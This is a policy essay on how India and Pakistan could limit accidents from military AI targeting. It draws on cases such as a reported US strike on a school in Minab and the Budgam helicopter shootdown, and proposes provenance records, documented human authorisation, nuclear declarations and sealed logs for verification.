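Suppose an analyst records in 2009 that a radio signal from a compound belongs to an artillery headquarters. In 2018 the headquarters moves and leaves its radios to a police unit. During a later crisis, a listening post picks up the signal. Software matches it with the 2009 record, labels the compound an artillery headquarters and gives the label a high score because the signals match almost perfectly. The label then appears on a shared map and a list of proposed targets. The officer who reviews the list sees a high score and a detection from that morning, but not when anyone last confirmed who was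 in the compound.

Fresh data can therefore make an old mistake harder to notice, because the signal is real and current and only its interpretation is out of date. Copying the 2009 record makes this worse, because the software may treat two copies as independent sources that agree. The Indian Navy captain Vikramaditya, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare*, warns that such systems' results may carry an "aura of technical authority" that makes people overconfident.

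### What "94 per cent" could mean

Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni headed the Indian army's information systems during the fighting of May 2025. That October, he told reporters that India's targeting system was more than 94 per cent accurate in "locating and enabling targeting", according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. The system compared live sensor feeds with the army's 26-year archive on Pakistani units.

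MyInd's *Artificial Intelligence enabled 94 per cent accuracy in targeting Pak assets* (2025) reports that the navy and air force could use the same data as the army, so one bad record could mislead all three services. It also reports that during the operation the army modified its application for collating electronic intelligence. If a target later proved wrong, investigators would need to know which version of the software had flagged it.

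None of the press accounts defines "accuracy", gives the number of cases the army tested, or explains how the army determined the right answers. Sahni said that the system let the army pinpoint where a gun or missile unit "would be located on the border", so accuracy seems to refer to location. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he claims "over 90 per cent accuracy" after describing how the army tracked Pakistani sensors and units. That figure could be the same result, loosely rounded, or a different one.

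One possible reading is that 94 per cent of the targets the system nominated were correct and 6 per cent were wrong. A list of 50 targets would then contain 50 × 0.06 = 3 errors on average. If the errors were independent, meaning that one error did not make another more likely, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. Other readings give very different results:

| Reading | Wrong targets in a list of 50 | Chance of at least one |
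|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent are wrong, independently | 3 on average | About 95 per cent |
| 10 per cent are wrong, independently | 5 on average | Over 99 per cent |
| 6 per cent are wrong, but in groups of ten that share one bad source | 3 on average | About 27 per cent, and then at least ten are wrong |
| The system found 94 per cent of the real Pakistani equipment | Unknown, because this does not count false targets | Unknown |
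| The system placed 94 per cent of equipment within a certain distance | Depends on the distance | Depends on the distance |

The weakest assumption in the first reading is probably that errors are independent. One outdated record of a regiment's radios could produce several wrong targets. Most lists would then be free of errors, but a bad list could lead to ten mistaken strikes in one night, which the other side would find hard to accept as an accident.

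The calculation also leaves out any review of the list by an officer. Officers might reject some of the wrong targets, though automation bias would make this less likely. It is unclear whether Sahni's figure describes the results before or after their review.

Accuracy also varies with conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, on the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The data are old and concern a different task, so they are no reason to think Sahni's figure is false. But a Pakistani delegation could learn very little from a single percentage about how the Indian system performs at night, in fog, or against decoys.

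### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

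The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but in October its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterms, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials who talked to journalists.

The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reports that the two were fenced off from each other between 2013 and 2016, and Bloomberg reports that walls and separate entrances were visible by about 2017. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An image from December 2025 shows people in front of the building, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Even so, Central Command, which ran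 the war, received target coding from the US Defense Intelligence Agency that still labelled the school a military target.

An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system separate from the main targeting database. Planners reportedly relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the images from 2018, which showed a playground. Perhaps the planners' imagery was older than reported, or nobody recognised what it showed.

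The Pentagon's target-development platform also had built-in alerts about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had, for reasons of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify that intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Work on target lists that could once take hours took staff minutes with Maven's help, and no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

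There is much less evidence against the AI itself. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so here. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound was a fixed site already on its lists.

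If the officials are right, AI contributed by speeding up the work and encouraging people to rely on a check that nobody was making. But stale data can cause such an error without AI. In 1999 flawed intelligence led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World.

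A UN fact-finding mission judged the Minab strike more harshly. It concluded in September that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission considered the failure to update and check the intelligence reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US State Department rejected the mission's report.

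The mission's account is consistent with an outdated database. A new report about a commander might have made an old record about the building seem newly confirmed, even though nobody had checked how the building was used. A provenance record should therefore state what someone checked as well as when.

### What a provenance record contains

The table continues the invented example of the compound. The last column suggests what an army could disclose after a mistaken strike without revealing how it gathers intelligence.

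| Field | Example | What the army could share |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | Radio signal from a named listening post | "Signal", "image" or "other", with human informants under "other" |
| Date collected | 02:10 on 14 March 2009 | The year, since an exact time might reveal when a satellite or aircraft passed |
| Last check | In 2016 an analyst confirmed the location but not the occupants | The year and what the analyst checked |
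| Changes | A note from 2019 mentions a new public entrance | Whether a later note contradicted the record, but not who wrote it |
| Confidence | "Probable", from one source | A broad level, but not the software's score |

The army could then explain its mistake in a few lines:

> We believed the building was a headquarters because of a signal we collected in 2009. In 2016 we checked its location but not who was using it. A note from 2019 described changes to the building, but it did not reach the target list.

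This would embarrass the army, though it would not reveal any listening post, agent or algorithm. The opponent might also learn that nobody had updated that part of the archive for years, but the army could limit this problem by rechecking similar records before it replied.

These fields are of little use if an army has not recorded them. Vikramaditya argues that India lacks the data standards its military systems need to work together. Some entries in a 26-year archive may well have no reliable date, and the army would have to treat them as expired until someone checked them.

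### Three possible undertakings

**Each side rechecks its old target data.** This is the easiest step, since neither army needs to disclose anything or trust the other. The analysis in South Asian Voices recommends regularly auditing, cleaning and revalidating archived data so that old errors do not stay in AI-supported systems. An army could set a time limit for each type of record, perhaps a few hours for a mobile launcher and a year for a building. It would also recheck the data just before striking anything near a school, a hospital or a dual-capable system.

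A warning about an expired record may not be enough, because the Americans reportedly ignored theirs. It would be safer to remove the target from the list until someone rechecks it. Commanders could object that a fast war would leave them with few approved targets, and in a long war they might be right. Letting a senior officer restore a target would at least make someone think about it.

Neither country could tell whether the other had rechecked its archive. But neither would gain much by cheating, since an army that skips the check wastes missiles on empty buildings. AI may also help with the checking. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven tools to review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already identified some anomalies.

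**The two sides could exchange lists of sites where an error would be most dangerous.** Their yearly exchange of lists of nuclear installations is an obvious model. They could begin with schools and hospitals next to military bases, because their locations are seldom secret. Semafor notes that Reuters found the Minab school by scanning Iranian business listings.

Dual-capable bases and nuclear command posts are harder to list. Their coordinates would help an attacker, and a government might be reluctant to admit what a base is for. South Asian Voices proposes an understanding on sensitive types of target, which would avoid giving coordinates. Restraint has some support in India. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, the former chief of defence staff, said that both sides should take nuclear targets out of conventional targeting, according to The Wire. He had already retired and did not propose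 exchanging lists.

A list could also create risks. An army might hide guns beside a listed hospital, or assume that any site missing from the list was a fair target. The agreement would have to state that leaving a site off the list has no legal meaning. A list also would not have prevented the accident Chauhan described at Kirana Hills, where nobody had aimed at the site. The hills lie only about 10 kilometres from the air base at Sargodha, and the loitering munition could circle for about two hours before it came down. Planners could still use a list to keep such munitions away from certain areas.

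**Both sides trace the data after an incident.** The side that fired would find the record behind the strike and share the fields in the last column of the table. The side that was hit would say when the site's use had changed, which the attacker might have no other way to learn. This is the hardest of the three because it requires an army to help its enemy understand a fatal mistake. The Pentagon delayed publishing its findings on Minab even under pressure from Congress.

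India and Pakistan would probably do better to start by promising to preserve the records and to disclose when someone last checked the target and whether any later information contradicted the record. Proving that nobody had altered the records is a separate verification problem.

### Data from other countries

Each army may also receive data it did not collect. In 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul R. Singh, India's deputy chief of army staff, claimed that China had given Pakistan live information during the May fighting. As evidence, he said that Pakistani officers had mentioned during talks between the DGMOs that an important Indian "vector", apparently a weapon or unit, was ready.

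Chauhan was much more cautious in August 2026. According to The Wire, he called it "speculation" to conclude that China had passed targeting data through secure links, though he did not rule it out. He said anyone could buy satellite images from American or Chinese companies. Pakistan had detected India moving BrahMos units, but he did not know whether it had done so through satellites or human informants.

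Other Indian claims suggest that Pakistan's information was poor. Chauhan said that Pakistani briefings had placed an Indian carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its true position. Mishra (2025) reports in *Pak expands satellite network after Sindoor intelligence gaps* that delayed and infrequent satellite images left Pakistan's army headquarters unaware of important developments. Neither claim disproves Singh's, since China could have passed on information about some Indian units but not others. But together they are a good reason not to treat a continuous Chinese feed as established fact.

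India also buys or seeks outside data. Swarajya reports that after the fighting, India approached several foreign companies that sell high-resolution satellite images. An agreement on provenance would therefore affect both armies' suppliers.

A buyer may receive only a finished image or a set of coordinates, without the raw data needed to check it. The supplier may also have collected the information days before delivering it. A provenance record should give the collection and delivery dates and note whether the buyer has independently confirmed the information. After an incident, an army could disclose that the data came from an outside supplier without giving the supplier's name, which the contract might require it to keep secret.

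The army that fired should still take responsibility. After Minab, people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the US government was responsible for data quality. If Pakistan struck the wrong building because of a Chinese image, India would not be satisfied to hear that Pakistan had trusted its supplier. India would also want to know whether China had only supplied the image or also chosen the target, and Pakistan might refuse to answer.

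### False images and recordings

False images may also mislead people about events in a conflict. After India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base on 10 May 2025, AI-generated combat footage, altered satellite images and deepfake videos spread on X, according to *National security issue* (2025), an opinion article in Dawn by a Pakistani policy adviser. The article puts most of the blame on Indian media.

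Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* describes a more alarming fake, a recording in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to announce a nuclear alert. The author, a doctoral candidate in Islamabad, gives no source for it. She also cites the 2022 missile accident as an example of faulty detection systems, but India's inquiry did not find that. The recording may well have existed, but her article is weak evidence that it did or that any commander heard it. Neither article is a neutral account of which country produced more of the false material.

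Fabricated material could also enter targeting data. Vikramaditya lists publicly available material among the sources that modern surveillance systems combine. If analysts added a fake video of a missile launcher to the archive, software might later match it to a real lorry. Each army could require another source to confirm any social media image before using it as evidence for a target.

The Dawn article calls for digital fingerprints that show where content came from. In content-provenance tools, roughly speaking, a camera or editing program signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed since. The signed record may also include the time, the device and any edits.

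A digital signature can show that a photograph came unaltered from the Indian army's press office, but not that it shows the place in the caption or that the press office is telling the truth. A missing signature proves little, because many genuine videos have none and social media sites often strip the information from files. Detection software may help with unsigned files, but it can miss good fakes and reject real recordings. Modern Diplomacy suggests that the two countries share a detector, perhaps one based on India's Vastav AI, but forgers in either government could use it to test their fakes.

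The two military press offices could take the more modest step of exchanging public keys and signing their statements, so that each army could quickly identify an announcement forged in the other's name. If an unsigned recording of a supposed nuclear alert appeared, either DGMO could call his counterpart and ask whether it was real.

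## Agreeing on documented human authorisation

A promise of "human control" may mean that a person can stop a weapon, or that a person approves each use of force. Neither promise includes a record of what the person did, and without one nobody can check afterwards. India and Pakistan could probably agree on keeping records more easily than on either form of control, because each army could keep its own and neither would have to give up a weapon.

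If an air-defence battery fires unless its operator objects, the operator can stop it but does not approve its fire. The battery fires whether he has studied the screen and agreed or fallen asleep.

| Level of control | What the person does | What a good record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Finds the target and orders the strike | Who gave the order, and why |
| Approving ("in the loop") | Accepts or rejects a target that software proposes | What the software proposed, and how long the person looked at it |
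| Supervising ("on the loop") | Can stop a system that will otherwise fire | Whether the person was watching and had time to object |
| Setting limits | Fixes the area, time and type of target, then cannot intervene | Who set the limits, and whether the weapon kept to them |

Vidhi Sharma and Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs make a similar distinction in an opinion article for Deccan Herald. They want a person in the loop to have a real veto, not just to sign a briefing document, and they want audit logs and documented reasoning that others can review afterwards. They would put these requirements in a binding treaty, which India has resisted, but an army could adopt them without one.

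### What the record must hold

An army should be able to fill in the same six fields for any use of force, though the answers come from different people and different moments:

| Field | Planned strike | Automated air defence | Drone that picks its target in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The officers who approved the target and ordered the launch | The officer who chose the firing mode, and the operator on duty | The officer who set the search area and launched the drone |
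| When | Time of approval and of the last review | When the mode began and ended, and the time of each shot | Time of launch, and the last moment when anyone could recall it |
| Under what authority | The order and the rules of engagement | The standing rules in force, and who signed them | The mission order, with its area, duration and permitted targets |
| What the system showed | The proposed target, the age of the data and any warnings | The object's track, label and identification signal | The last image sent back |
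| What someone checked | Who uses the building, and who is nearby | Friendly flights and civil air traffic | Civilians and sensitive sites across the whole area |
| What someone overruled | A warning, or an analyst's objection | A label that the crew rejected | A limit that planners relaxed |

The column for drones depends heavily on what officers write before launch, because a loitering munition destroys its memory on impact and jamming may stop it from sending anything back.

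The record also needs to include the software version. Sharma and Vishnoi point out that an update or retraining can change how an AI system behaves without physically changing the weapon. An officer's authority to use one version may therefore not cover a later one.

An army can't usefully say "under what authority" it acted unless it has already decided who may authorise what. *Who Fires The Shot?* (Oktenli, 2026) proposes that countries operating autonomous weapons together should map each country's authority to use force and require several cryptographic signatures. India and Pakistan could each draw up their own map; they don't need a joint one. After an incident, each could disclose the rank and role of the person responsible without giving a name.

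### Why air defence needs approval in advance

Suppose a battery first detects a low-flying object 30 kilometres away. A missile moving at a kilometre a second arrives in 30 seconds, while a drone flying at 180 km/h takes ten minutes. That is plenty of time to consider one drone, but if forty arrive together, the operator has only 15 seconds for each.

Officers therefore have to give some of their approval beforehand, as rules about where, when and at what the battery may fire. India already does this to some extent. The Hindu describes air corridors reserved for friendly aircraft, and "weapons free" areas where nobody may fly and air defences have authority in advance to fire.

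A written rule might read: "Until 06:00, this battery may fire without further approval at objects that approach the base faster than 300 metres a second outside the civil air corridor." Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so the rule would give some protection to an airliner that strayed from the corridor. But many cruise missiles fly at about the same speed, so the crew would need separate approval to shoot at one of those and would have about two minutes to get it.

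The officer who signs such a rule authorises every shot it permits, so the record has to start with that signature. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with American Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The missiles' automated tracking and identification systems failed, but an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed, and a record that began with the launch would miss that practice.

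Advance approval is open to abuse, because a general could sign one broad rule in peacetime and call every later shot authorised. Each rule should expire within hours or days, and widening it should require a new signature.

Lack of time is also a poor excuse in a planned strike. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that uses AI to speed up its own attacks cannot then claim it had no time for precautions. An air-defence crew has a better case, because the attacker determines how much time it has to respond.

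### The helicopter at Budgam

On 27 February 2019, the day after India's strike at Balakot, an Indian air-defence missile shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter at Budgam, near Srinagar, killing six air force personnel and a civilian on the ground. The Indian and Pakistani air forces were fighting about 100 kilometres away at the time. People made the decisive mistakes, and the reported findings do not mention AI.

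Unnamed sources gave the press the findings of the air force's inquiry. According to ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash*, the inquiry called the event a "system failure" and blamed the base's chief operations officer and its senior air traffic control officer. The weapon operators mistook the helicopter for an unmanned aircraft. Air traffic control was in contact with the crew and knew they were coming back. The command network that watches for aircraft from Pakistan had not classed the helicopter as hostile.

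The helicopter's transponder, which would have identified it as friendly, was off. Air headquarters had ordered crews to keep transponders on, but people at the base habitually switched them off because the devices interfered with civilian transmissions and could reveal an aircraft to the enemy. Rediff (2019) also reported "vital gaps" in communication between the ground staff and the crew. India's air chief later admitted the shootdown was "our big mistake", according to Scroll.

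The inquiry took nearly six months. With a record made at the time, investigators could have answered the main questions that afternoon. The record would have shown that the chief operations officer decided to shoot, as ThePrint later reported, that the command network had not marked the aircraft as hostile, and that the battery had apparently not checked with air traffic control. If the battery had shot down a Pakistani airliner, Pakistan is unlikely to have waited six months for these facts.

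Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give a starker example of people disregarding a machine. By their account, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved either aircraft.

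The legal aftermath of Budgam shows why officers may dislike keeping such records. A court martial ruled that the chief operations officer should be dismissed, but a High Court case delayed the sentence, The Hindu reported. He and the air traffic controller also challenged the inquiry before the Armed Forces Tribunal, which upheld it, according to The Tribune. After that case, and the dismissals that followed the 2022 missile accident, an officer might well write as little as possible. Software should therefore fill in most of the record, and the officer should add a sentence or two of reasons.

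### Does a signature show judgement?

A complete record can still describe a careless decision, because of automation bias. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

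In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because they count trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the study's statistical model gives about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may have done so only because they were confident in their first answer.

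Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot prove it, and the cadets were not under fire. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. An Indian officer told that a targeting system is 94 per cent accurate might defer to it in the same way. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

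Other experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated decisions about whether to kill, in which an AI disagreed with participants at random. Participants often reversed their choices, and their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent.

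A little knowledge of AI may make people more easily swayed by its advice. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, none of them in South Asia. Participants with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A half-day course could therefore leave officers more easily swayed than no course at all.

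Asking officers whether they defer to the AI would reveal little, because people are bad at noticing their own biases. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant mentioned blindly following the AI. This is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that none of them did.

The best-known wartime example, the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets in Gaza, is disputed. Human Rights Watch relies on +972 Magazine, which reported that officers in many cases only confirmed that the target was male. One officer reportedly described himself as a rubber stamp. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, think the account of checks lasting seconds is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a log of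 when each officer opened and closed each file might settle the question.

The time an officer keeps a file open is weak evidence that he reviewed it, because he may not be reading it. The number of proposals he rejects is better evidence. If a system's makers say that 6 per cent of its proposals are wrong, an officer who reviews 500 should find about 30 bad ones. If he has rejected none, either the system is much better than its makers claim or he is not really checking.

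An officer could defeat that test too, by rejecting a few targets at random. Officers would find it harder to fool a commander who slipped false targets into exercises and counted how many they caught, as airport managers do to test baggage screeners. Neither army would show the other its scores, but each could say that it runs such tests.

An army's software should show officers its reasons as well as a confidence score, and save both. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from a recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. They used it better when it displayed how it had made its calculations, but displaying its confidence did not help. The army should also record how long the officer had been on duty. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic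 target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired participants were more confident in their false alarms.

### India's framework, and the question for Pakistan

India has a framework for evaluating its military AI, but the framework's main principles do not cover this problem. In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, and Samir Kamat, head of the state's defence research organisation, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. The Week (2024) lists its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Guidelines published with it describe measures for developers to take when building a system.

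Human control is not one of the five principles, though the detailed guidelines may cover it. A targeting system could satisfy all five even if the officer using it approved every proposal without reading it. The law firm JSA says that India's policies on military AI are not legally enforceable and that coordination is limited.

It is unclear whether Pakistan has an equivalent of India's ETAI framework. Public accounts of its air force's AI centre describe the systems the centre works on and mention no rules for evaluating them, but such rules may exist internally. An organiser could ask the Pakistani side before a first meeting. If Pakistan has no equivalent, India might add a principle on documented authorisation to ETAI while Pakistan drafted its own short framework, without the two having to negotiate.

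### A declaration on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the principle does not define "control". According to The News International, the Fudan University scholar Jiang has since proposed firmer limits, which would stop AI from deciding on nuclear use by itself or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

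India and Pakistan each already have a document that assigns decisions on using nuclear weapons to people, though neither document deals with AI. Under the doctrine India summarised publicly in 2003, only the civilian political leadership, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, can authorise nuclear retaliation. Pakistan's 2010 law gives control of nuclear weapons to its National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs and which includes the military chiefs.

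Parallel declarations would suit India better than a joint one, because each capital could publish its own text without a meeting. A possible wording is:

> [India/Pakistan] declares that only people with lawful authority will decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. No computer system will make that decision or issue a launch order that such a person has not given. Before anyone acts on a warning from an automated system, a person will compare it with at least one independent source. This declaration does not change [India's/Pakistan's] nuclear doctrine or its position in any negotiation.

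"People with lawful authority" is deliberately vague. "Civilian leaders" would match India's doctrine, but Pakistan might object because its military chiefs share in the decision. The sentence about an independent source would be the hardest to accept, because commanders would have only minutes to compare the sources and may fear that an enemy would begin an attack by blinding the independent one.

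Critics can fairly say that most of this requires neither government to give anything up, and neither could inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. A leader who ordered a launch because of misleading software output would still have complied with the first two sentences.

That is largely right about those two sentences, and neither army should lower its guard because of them. But even an easy promise can be awkward to break. If a general later proposed automatic launch to save time, the prime minister would have to withdraw a published commitment, and the other side would notice. The sentence on independent sources would require work immediately, because officers would have to write a procedure and practise it.

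The two governments could also repeat their declarations every 1 January, when they exchange their lists of nuclear installations. If one left out its declaration one year, the other could ask why.

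## Verifying what the other side says

India and Pakistan can already check many statements about a stray weapon's flight, because each has radars and can collect the wreckage, but they have almost no way to check statements about the weapon's software. Sealed logs, in which each army commits to its records before anyone asks to see them, could make more of those statements checkable while revealing little secret information. No army has announced that it uses sealed logs for this purpose.

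### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors can look at a missile or measure it. A 1987 US–Soviet treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons they gave off.

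Nobody can count from outside how many of an army's drones can choose their own targets, because autonomy may be only a setting on a drone that a person normally controls, as Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. Inspectors could read the code, but in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann warns that an army could upload a different version soon after they left.

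Altmann also expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. An inspector of India's Akashteer air-defence system, for example, might learn what kind of drone it would ignore.

Even an inspector with the complete program might not learn enough to verify the other side's claims about it. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical values set in training, few of which mean anything to a human reader. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that methods for interpreting such systems do not yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

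Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns very large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how states develop and use them. Three rely on hardware, such as security features in chips and devices that monitor the data passing between them. The proposals apply to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, whereas a loitering munition might need a single small chip. Engineers have also not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

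The other three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying, all of which could also apply to small systems. Only spying seems realistic between India and Pakistan, since either army would probably treat an officer who reported a violation to the other side as a traitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because physical inspections can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But India and Pakistan would probably take longer to agree on inspections than engineers would take to finish the technology.

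### How much the lack of inspection has mattered

None of the nuclear agreements between India and Pakistan provides for monitoring. The Stimson Center memo calls it ironic that two states that trust each other so little take each other's word.

Arms control agreements often lack independent verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements by how the parties check compliance. At the highest level, an independent body can confirm what states say. Below that, states report on themselves, or can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight at all, though this figure is best treated as rough because the analysis came out of a two-day research event. India and Pakistan's yearly lists of nuclear installations and notices of missile tests would probably count as self-reporting.

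The lack of inspection seems to have done only limited damage so far. The Stimson memo suggests that India's unannounced missile test in 2016 may have caused resentment in Pakistan because Pakistan had come to expect notice. However, while Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession during the standoff of 2001–2002, before the two states had agreed to give notice, neither state tested missiles after the Mumbai attacks of 2008 or in the aftermath of Balakot in 2019. The memo rightly does not credit the agreement for this change.

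These arrangements have probably survived without inspectors because cheating brings little advantage. A government that leaves a nuclear site off its list weakens its own claim that the site is protected, and a ballistic missile test is hard to hide for long. Promises about software are different, because an army that secretly let its air-defence batteries fire without approval would gain speed, and its rival might never notice.

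New inspection rights are unlikely. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The Stimson memo quotes the Pakistani analyst Adil Sultan, who thinks political leaders in India and Pakistan would have to change their thinking significantly before accepting a verification regime. Any checks will therefore have to rely on what each side can see for itself and what the other chooses to reveal.

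### From the cheapest check to the costliest

The table ranks the options by how much secret information they expose, starting with the least.

| Means | What it can prove | What it exposes | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | What a government has promised | Almost nothing | In use |
| Radar tracks and wreckage | A weapon's path, speed, type and some of its equipment | How well the observer's radars work, if it publishes the tracks | In use; Pakistan published radar data in 2022 |
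| Commercial satellite images | Visible changes on the ground | Little, since anyone can buy them | In use |
| Sealed log | That a record existed by a certain time and has not changed | Nothing until the owner opens a record, and then only that record | Prototype for nuclear warheads; proposal for remotely operated weapons |
| Demonstration | That one object was in a certain state on one day | What the owner chooses to show | Tried at French nuclear plants; proposal for missile silos |
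| Third-party check | Whether secret records support a statement | Possibly a great deal, but to the third party | Tried under nuclear and chemical treaties; proposal for autonomous weapons |
| Joint inquiry | Potentially the most about a cause | A great deal, directly to the rival | Pakistan requested one in 2022, and India did not respond |

Declarations are easier to check in an open political system. In 1991 and 1992, the United States and Russia each promised to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, without inspections. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Patton and Podvig (2025) are certain that the United States kept its promise, because outsiders can follow its military planning and purchasing. They are much less confident that Russia did.

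India's fuller disclosures and the Delhi court case over the 2022 missile accident show a similar difference between India and Pakistan. If both made the same declaration, India's would probably be easier to check, and an Indian negotiator could fairly complain about that.

**Wreckage** can sometimes show whether a drone could act by itself. Kallenborn writes that if a recovered drone apparently could not receive remote commands, that would be strong evidence that it operated autonomously, while the lack of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that it could not have done so. Finding such a chip shows little, because a drone may use one just to process images for its pilot.

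Investigators may also recover flight logs and video, but military drones can encrypt their data or self-destruct. The side that holds the wreckage could tamper with it, so that side should photograph the parts where they fell and promptly send the other side the serial numbers.

A drone's behaviour in flight is weaker evidence of autonomy. A drone that reacts faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones that adjust to events together, may be acting autonomously. But Kallenborn notes that drones following routes set before launch can also look coordinated.

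**Satellite images** can show where equipment is, but not how its software is set. Patton and Podvig suggest that a state could place barriers outside a nuclear weapons store, so that images would show whether anyone had moved the barriers to take a weapon out. In a crisis, India and Pakistan could similarly park their loitering munition launchers in the open, far from the border. Images would show where those launchers were, but not whether others were hidden elsewhere.

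Demonstrations work best for objects that take time to change. In one of Patton and Podvig's examples, a state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes a sealed list of 200 empty silos, uses a public source of random numbers to select one, and opens it the next day for commercial satellites to photograph. A day's notice is safe because removing a missile takes many hours.

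An officer could change an air-defence battery's firing mode in seconds. A demonstration that the battery fires only on its operator's command would therefore prove very little about how it would operate the next day. The host also decides what to show, and the other side may decline to attend.

### A sealed log, step by step

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. In one common version, the string is 64 characters long. Changing a single letter of the file changes the string completely. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or make a second file with the same string.

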